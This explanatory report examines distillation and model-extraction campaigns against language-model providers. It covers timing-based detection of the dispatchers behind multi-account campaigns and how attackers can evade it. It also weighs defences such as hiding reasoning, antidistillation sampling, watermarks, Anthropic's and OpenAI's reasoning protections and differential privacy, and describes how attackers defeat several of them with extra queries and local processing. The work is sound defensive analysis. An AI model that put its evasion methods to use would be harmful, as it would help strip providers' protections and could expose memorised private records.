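A campaign with thousands of accounts needs software, called a dispatcher, to decide which account sends each request. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, November 2026) showed that dispatchers often leave a pattern in the times at which requests start and finish. Detection based on this pattern doesn't use the content of the queries, so it can work on campaigns whose queries look ordinary.

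Suppose eight copies of a program share 40 accounts, and each copy waits for an answer before sending its next request. Any account may be busy or idle, but there are never more than eight requests in progress. The accounts effectively take turns. If *X_i* is the number of requests in progress on account *i*, and *N* is the total, then

$$R=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(N)}{\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(X_i)}$$

is about 1 for unrelated customers and lower for accounts that take turns. If two accounts alternate perfectly, the total is always one, so its variance and *R* are both zero. For the eight programs, *R* is about 0.2 if each is busy 80% of the time and picks accounts at random.

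The method is most useful when a provider already knows some of a campaign's accounts. Given a fifth of them, it ranked the rest above unrelated accounts 92–100% of the time within 20 minutes for four of the dispatchers tested. It did nearly as well when Khilar added simulated campaigns to real traffic from 1,611 to 3,069 active accounts on Chutes, a public platform that runs language models. It did worse on other dispatchers, and for one the ranking was no better than chance. Even in a test where the ranking was right 97% of the time, if an investigator had taken as many accounts from the top as the campaign contained, 28% would have been innocent.

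Searching without any known accounts worked much worse. The search missed the simulated campaign in all three hours of Chutes traffic that Khilar examined, but it found 46 real accounts that had each completed between 183 and 191 requests in an hour. Random assignment would have given a standard deviation of about 14 requests, so one program was almost certainly assigning requests to them in turn. Nobody outside the platform knows whether this was abuse. One of the four dispatchers that Khilar traced so well belonged to a simulated company spreading its own work over several accounts, and its timing looked just like a campaign's. If there are ten such companies for every campaign, only one alarm in 11 is correct.

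Some ways of distributing requests also produce exactly the same timing as requests from independent customers, and Khilar proves that no timing test can detect these methods more often than it raises false alarms. They barely slowed a simulated attacker when the provider's limits were loose. When each account could send only a few requests a minute and the attacker could run few programs at once, the attacker's speed fell to 55–61% of the original. Strict limits on each account can therefore slow an attacker who has learned to avoid timing tests.

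### What network and payment data add

Both of Khilar's methods assume that the provider has no other way to link the accounts, but in practice it often does. Besides the payment and metadata matches behind its February accusations, Anthropic noticed that DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic, and other companies confirmed some of its findings from their own platforms. Such links help to show who is behind the accounts, which queries and timing can't. Benchmark queries from ten accounts are easy to explain if one registered company owns them all, but not if the accounts supposedly belong to ten unrelated people.

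A provider can rarely link all the accounts involved. Anthropic describes reseller networks that replace each banned account with a new one and send traffic through cloud platforms as well as Anthropic's own service. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the companies named in the agencies' September advisory also used aggregators, which offer many providers' models through one service. A provider may then see only the aggregator's payment details, not the customer's.

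Query monitoring works far better when a provider can already link some of a campaign's accounts. Khilar started with 30% of the accounts, which payment records might reveal, and added those whose queries shifted most closely with theirs. This recovered 96–100% of the campaign among 2,500 to 10,000 accounts, where searching from queries alone had failed. The test was easier than real detection, because the method was given the number of accounts to find and used thresholds that a provider couldn't have set in advance. Timing can also connect more accounts to those linked by payment, including accounts bought separately that share no card or address.

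Detection can also start from distinctive queries. Khilar cites an October 2026 statement by Anthropic that its classifiers often ban a distillation account within two hours of the account joining a campaign, with a false-positive rate below 0.1%. This suggests that many real campaigns are less careful than the simulated ones. For example, the accounts behind the largest campaign Anthropic has reported all used the same fixed prompt. But if 0.1% is the share of ordinary accounts wrongly flagged, a provider with a million customers could still wrongly flag up to 1,000 of them, so it would need an appeals process.

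## How far can changing the answers prevent copying?

Changing a model's answers can make them less useful for training another model, but most of the measured effects are small or shrink once the attacker does a little more work. The best evidence is for hiding the model's reasoning. Anthropic believes that this and related measures have drastically cut what distillers get from Claude, although nobody has shown how much worse the distillers' student models became. Memorised records need a different kind of protection, which has to start in training.

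Suppose the clinic's model writes two pages of reasoning before it names a diagnosis. A doctor mostly needs the diagnosis and a short explanation. A developer training a student model would much rather have the two pages, because they show how to get from the symptoms to the diagnosis. Withholding them hurts the developer more than the doctor. But a correct diagnosis is also training material, so a defence that keeps the answers useful to doctors can't make them worthless for training.

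To judge a defence, one needs three scores for the student: its accuracy before training (*s*₀), after training on ordinary answers (*s_c*) and after training on protected ones (*s_d*). The share of the benefit that the defence removes is

$$\frac{s_c-s_d}{s_c-s_0}$$

If a student model scores 50% before copying, 70% after training on the original answers and 60% after training on the altered ones, the defence removes half the benefit of copying. If the student had started at 59%, the same ten-point loss would remove 91% of the benefit. Published results often leave out the starting score.

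### Hiding the reasoning

OpenAI and Anthropic both show customers summaries of some models' reasoning instead of the full text, as Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues note in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026). According to a Chinese news report by 许, *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, Anthropic found that a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. The report doesn't give the student's score before training, so we can't tell how much of the benefit the summaries removed. It would be about 83% if the student started at 70%, but only 21% if it started at 40%.

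In OpenAI's similar experiment, students trained on the full reasoning also did better. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that the students had some light reinforcement learning after training on the copied material, so the advantage survived at least that much further training.

Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, are much more pessimistic. They point out that researchers usually test a student as soon as it has trained on the answers, whereas a real developer would probably go on to reinforcement learning. Some defences that had looked effective failed after reinforcement learning. They also found that material customers can easily get from current interfaces improved a student's reasoning as much as the full hidden reasoning did. They conclude that a defence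 probably won't work if it reveals enough to reconstruct the reasoning approximately.

The two companies' results and this one may both be right. A student model can learn much of what the summaries leave out, but only with a lot of reinforcement learning. The developers accused in 2026 probably do far more than a light round of it, so the pessimistic result is more relevant to them.

Replacing an agent's reasoning with a summary also hurts honest customers. O'Shei objects that they pay for the reasoning tokens and need to read them, since the reasoning often shows the first sign that an agent is going wrong. With only a summary, a customer may not notice the problem until the agent has deleted something.

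### Changing the text itself

Other defences leave the reasoning visible but make it harder to learn from. In antidistillation sampling, which Savani, Trockman and colleagues introduced in 2025, the provider uses a small stand-in student to estimate how much each possible next token would harm a student that learned from it. If *p*(*y*) is the model's usual probability for token *y* and Δ(*y*) is the estimated harm, the model picks *y* with a probability proportional to

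$$p(y)\,e^{\lambda\Delta(y)}$$

where λ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose two words could come next, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and λΔ is 0 for the first and 1 for the second. The second word's probability then rises from 40% to 64%. If it is also the worse word, the customer gets a worse answer.

The defence can also make the model itself much less accurate. On a set of school maths problems, it lowered the student's accuracy by about 40% and the model's own accuracy by about 20%, which is a bigger loss than a clinic could accept.

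In DOGe, a 2025 defence by Li, Tan and colleagues, the provider fine-tunes the model instead of altering each choice of token, so that its answers stay useful to customers but hinder a student model trained on them. In Trace Rewriting, a 2026 defence by Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, a language model rewrites each answer before the customer sees it, so the provider pays to generate text twice.

Anthropic has also tried planting false information. Libon and colleagues cite an analysis of the leaked Claude Code source showing that the service could add fake tool definitions to the system prompt. A student model trained on recordings of such sessions would presumably learn to call tools that don't exist.

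### When is a defence broken?

Whether antidistillation sampling works depends heavily on the attacker. Libon and colleagues propose that anyone who tests such a defence should state the query budget *Q*, the number of distinct prompts *D* that the attacker has, and what the interface lets customers send and see. They set no limit on what the attacker does on their own computers, because the provider can't control it.

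In earlier tests, the attacker nearly always sent each prompt once and trained on whatever came back. Libon and colleagues repeated the original test of antidistillation sampling, with the same models and 5,231 maths problems, but let the attacker do more. They considered only settings where the protected model still solved at least 70% of the problems.

| What the attacker could do | What happened to the defence |
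|---|---|
| Send each prompt once and train on the raw answers | The student's accuracy fell by about 40% |
| Also process the answers locally | The student recovered much of the loss |
| Also send at least twice as many queries as prompts | At the three weakest settings, the student recovered nearly all of it |
| Also use one extra input feature that some providers offer | With enough queries, the student recovered nearly all of it at every setting |

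In the original test, the stronger settings left the student worse than it was before training. A developer who noticed the drop would discard the answers, so the result overstates the defence's success. Local processing alone raised the student above its starting score at every setting, without extra queries.

The third row shows why having many accounts could help an attacker. Good prompts are hard to write in bulk, so an attacker may run out of them before running out of queries. With more accounts, the attacker can collect more answers to the same prompts and choose among them. Providers' query limits don't help much, because the defence makes honest customers retry too. If a weakened model solves each problem 70% of the time, a customer needs 1/0.7, or about 1.4, attempts on average to get a correct answer, and more if some problems are much harder than others. Libon and colleagues gave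 the attacker only as many queries as such a customer would need. At the stronger settings, this was enough to recover nearly all of the student's accuracy.

A provider could make the model's random choices depend on the prompt and a secret key, and not on the account. A hundred accounts that send the same prompt would then get the same answer, so an attacker would gain nothing by asking again. As with a shared cache, bad answers would also become permanent. The method does nothing against an attacker who has plenty of different prompts.

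Libon and colleagues recommend giving the attacker in a test a budget that a real attacker could have, testing the defence behind the interface that customers will use, repeating the test whenever the interface changes, and reporting results for several kinds of attacker. Their own study covers one defence, small models and one set of maths problems. They also didn't look for the strongest possible attack, so a determined attacker might do better.

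### Testing the defences against several attacks

In October 2026, Liu, Zhao and colleagues published a benchmark, *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, that compares defences across attacks. They trained each student model on 1,000 answers from Qwen2.5-72B, an open model. One attack trains the student directly on the answers, another generates its own follow-up queries, and a third trains the student to prefer the target's answers to its own. The table gives the student's average accuracy on six tests and the change in percentage points under each defence.

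| Attack | Ordinary answers | Antidistillation sampling | DOGe | Trace Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct training | 57.6% | −0.8 | −1.1 | −0.3 |
| Follow-up queries | 63.3% | −3.5 | +0.4 | −0.8 |
| Preference training | 57.7% | +0.6 | −0.2 | −0.6 |

Only Trace Rewriting lowered all three scores, each by less than a point. Liu and colleagues don't report repeated training runs, so most of these differences could be due to chance. The 3.5-point loss under antidistillation sampling is probably the exception, and that method also made the student's answers much less similar to the target's. They didn't measure how much worse the protected answers were for honest customers.

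The defences may have performed poorly because the students gained very little from the answers, which left little benefit to remove. In a separate test with Llama models and no defence, a student trained directly on the answers scored 60.7% after 100 queries, 61.1% after 1,000 and 60.5% after 10,000. The benchmark also lacks the students' scores before training, so we can't calculate the share of the benefit that each defence removed. About 80% of the prompts were general chat, which probably contains less step-by-step reasoning for a defence to spoil than the maths problems in the original test of antidistillation sampling.

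The benchmark is better evidence that a defence can work against one attack and fail against another. This was also true of monitoring, where two of the three query monitors caught every batch of the follow-up queries but none caught more than 5% of the batches of ordinary-looking queries.

### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's answers. It doesn't stop anyone from copying the model, but a student may pick up the pattern, which would help the provider prove where the training data came from. In one common design, a secret key marks a share γ of the possible tokens as favoured at each step, and the model chooses those slightly more often. If a student picks favoured tokens a share *g* of the time over *n* tokens, the excess in standard deviations is

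$$z=(g-\gamma)\sqrt{\frac{n}{\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

With γ = 0.25 and *g* = 0.26, the z-score is 2.3 for 10,000 tokens and 7.3 for 100,000. So even a faint pattern should be detectable in enough text, provided the student has learned it and an unrelated model would score close to zero.

Neither condition held reliably in the benchmark. Liu and colleagues tested three watermarks, ADFP, GINSEW and Radioactivity, on the same three attacks. All nine students trained on watermarked answers came within 0.7 points of the accuracy of students trained on ordinary answers. This confirms that watermarks don't prevent copying and indirectly suggests that they didn't make the answers much worse. But ADFP left no detectable signal in two of its three students and almost none in the third, and GINSEW's scores were all practically zero.

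Radioactivity's test produced a more worrying result for the follow-up attack. It gave the watermarked student a *p*-value of about 2.5 in 100 million, and almost the same value to a student that had never seen a watermarked answer. A provider that relied on this test in court could present seemingly overwhelming evidence that a developer had trained on watermarked text when the developer had never collected any.

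Liu and colleagues also tested attackers who process the answers to weaken the watermark before training. These tests provide little evidence about whether watermarks survive, since there was no clear signal to remove. However, both processing methods made the student less accurate and its answers less similar to the target's. Accuracy fell by 0.1 to 3.6 points with one method and by 5.2 to 11.4 points with the other.

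A provider could check whether a suspected student answers like the target without using a watermark. The benchmark's version of this test, DuFFin, also failed. The three students agreed with the target on 25% to 47% of 508 test questions, while another model from the target's family, which Liu and colleagues hadn't trained on the target's answers, agreed on 70.5%.

### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's defences, which it described in October 2026, focus on its models' reasoning. Its interface returns the reasoning in encrypted blocks, which customers send back as a conversation continues. *Preserved thinking* explains that the newest models now check that each block comes back with the same earlier messages, tools and system prompt that produced it. Otherwise, the customer gets an error or can choose to continue without that reasoning. For some models, the check applies only to accounts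 opened since 31 August, but for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 it applies to all accounts.

On several models, a block also works only for the account that created it or for linked accounts. This restriction targets pooling, because a distiller can no longer easily move collected material to new accounts after Anthropic bans the old ones.

According to 许, Anthropic also runs a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning. Accounts that keep trying face tighter limits and, since 24 September, have had to pay for the blocked requests. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts for distillation.

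The problems for honest developers are mostly practical. Developers whose software shortens long conversations or changes an agent's tools halfway through may have to rewrite it. If they drop the affected reasoning instead, the model can write far more tokens. Customers the classifier blocks by mistake may still have to pay. Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by refusing distillers' traffic, which amounted to trillions of tokens.

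Anthropic describes the estimate of 90 to 99% as a reduction in the data that distillers harvest, based on early evidence. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), which carries a Reuters story, gives the measure more narrowly as "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers", now 10 to 100 times lower. This excludes ordinary answers and summaries, which are still useful for training, and probably also any extraction that Anthropic hasn't noticed.

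Cutting the data by 99% can reduce what a student learns by much less than 99%. In the Llama test, the directly trained student's accuracy didn't fall at all when the number of queries was cut from 10,000 to 100. That student learned unusually little from the extra answers, but most students gain less from each additional answer than from the last. Interconnects describes the benefits of distillation as "very jagged". A small amount of data can produce a large improvement in an area where the developer has no good training methods of its own, and almost none elsewhere. The remaining 1 to 10% of the data could therefore be very useful to a distiller who chooses it carefully.

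Anthropic could get closer to an answer by comparing a student model trained on the material distillers collected before the new measures with one trained on what they can still collect. The comparison wouldn't account for distillers who switch to a provider with weaker defences, a risk Anthropic raises.

OpenAI published a different measure in November, in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. O'Shei reports that in OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra but only 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts are independent, an attacker needs about 500 per success instead of about two. Thousands of accounts could still make that many attempts, but the failures would give OpenAI many more chances to notice the accounts. These rates are for the attacks OpenAI tried, and a new kind of attack could succeed more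 often.

### Protecting memorised records

All these defences rely on a student model needing a lot of good training data. Someone looking for Alice's medical note needs only one answer, and if the clinic's model has memorised the note, that answer may survive a 99% cut in harvested data. A summary can contain her diagnosis just as the full reasoning can, and a watermark would only help to show which model leaked it.

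Training with differential privacy addresses this risk directly. In the usual method, the developer computes a separate gradient *g_i* for each of the *n* records in a batch, shrinks any gradient longer than a limit *C*, and adds random noise before updating the model:

$$\tilde g=\frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i\min\!\left(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right)+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2I)\right)$$

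The limit keeps any one record from changing the model much, and the noise hides the change that remains. The resulting guarantee, ε, holds however many accounts query the model. Suppose a model trained without Alice's note has a one in a billion chance of writing it in any one answer, and attackers send a million queries in total. The chance that the note appears at least once is about 0.1%. If the developer adds the note to the training data at ε = 2, that chance can rise by a factor of at most *e*², to about 0.74%. (In practice, the guarantee usually also allows a small extra probability of failure.)

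The protection weakens quickly if the same text appears in several records. With ten copies of the note, the factor rises from *e*² to *e*²⁰, or about 485 million, which is too large to offer any protection. A developer therefore has to remove duplicates or treat all of a patient's records as one.

This protection reduces accuracy. PATE's students, which get their privacy from noisy votes instead, give a rough idea of how much. They lost less than a point of accuracy on handwritten digits but almost seven points on the 150 symbols. A clinic's model would probably lose the most accuracy on rare diseases, because the noise can hide patterns found in only a few patients' records.

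Differential privacy doesn't make the model harder to copy. A student model trained on a private model's answers can imitate its behaviour as well as it could without differential privacy, and the guarantee for the patients also covers the copy.
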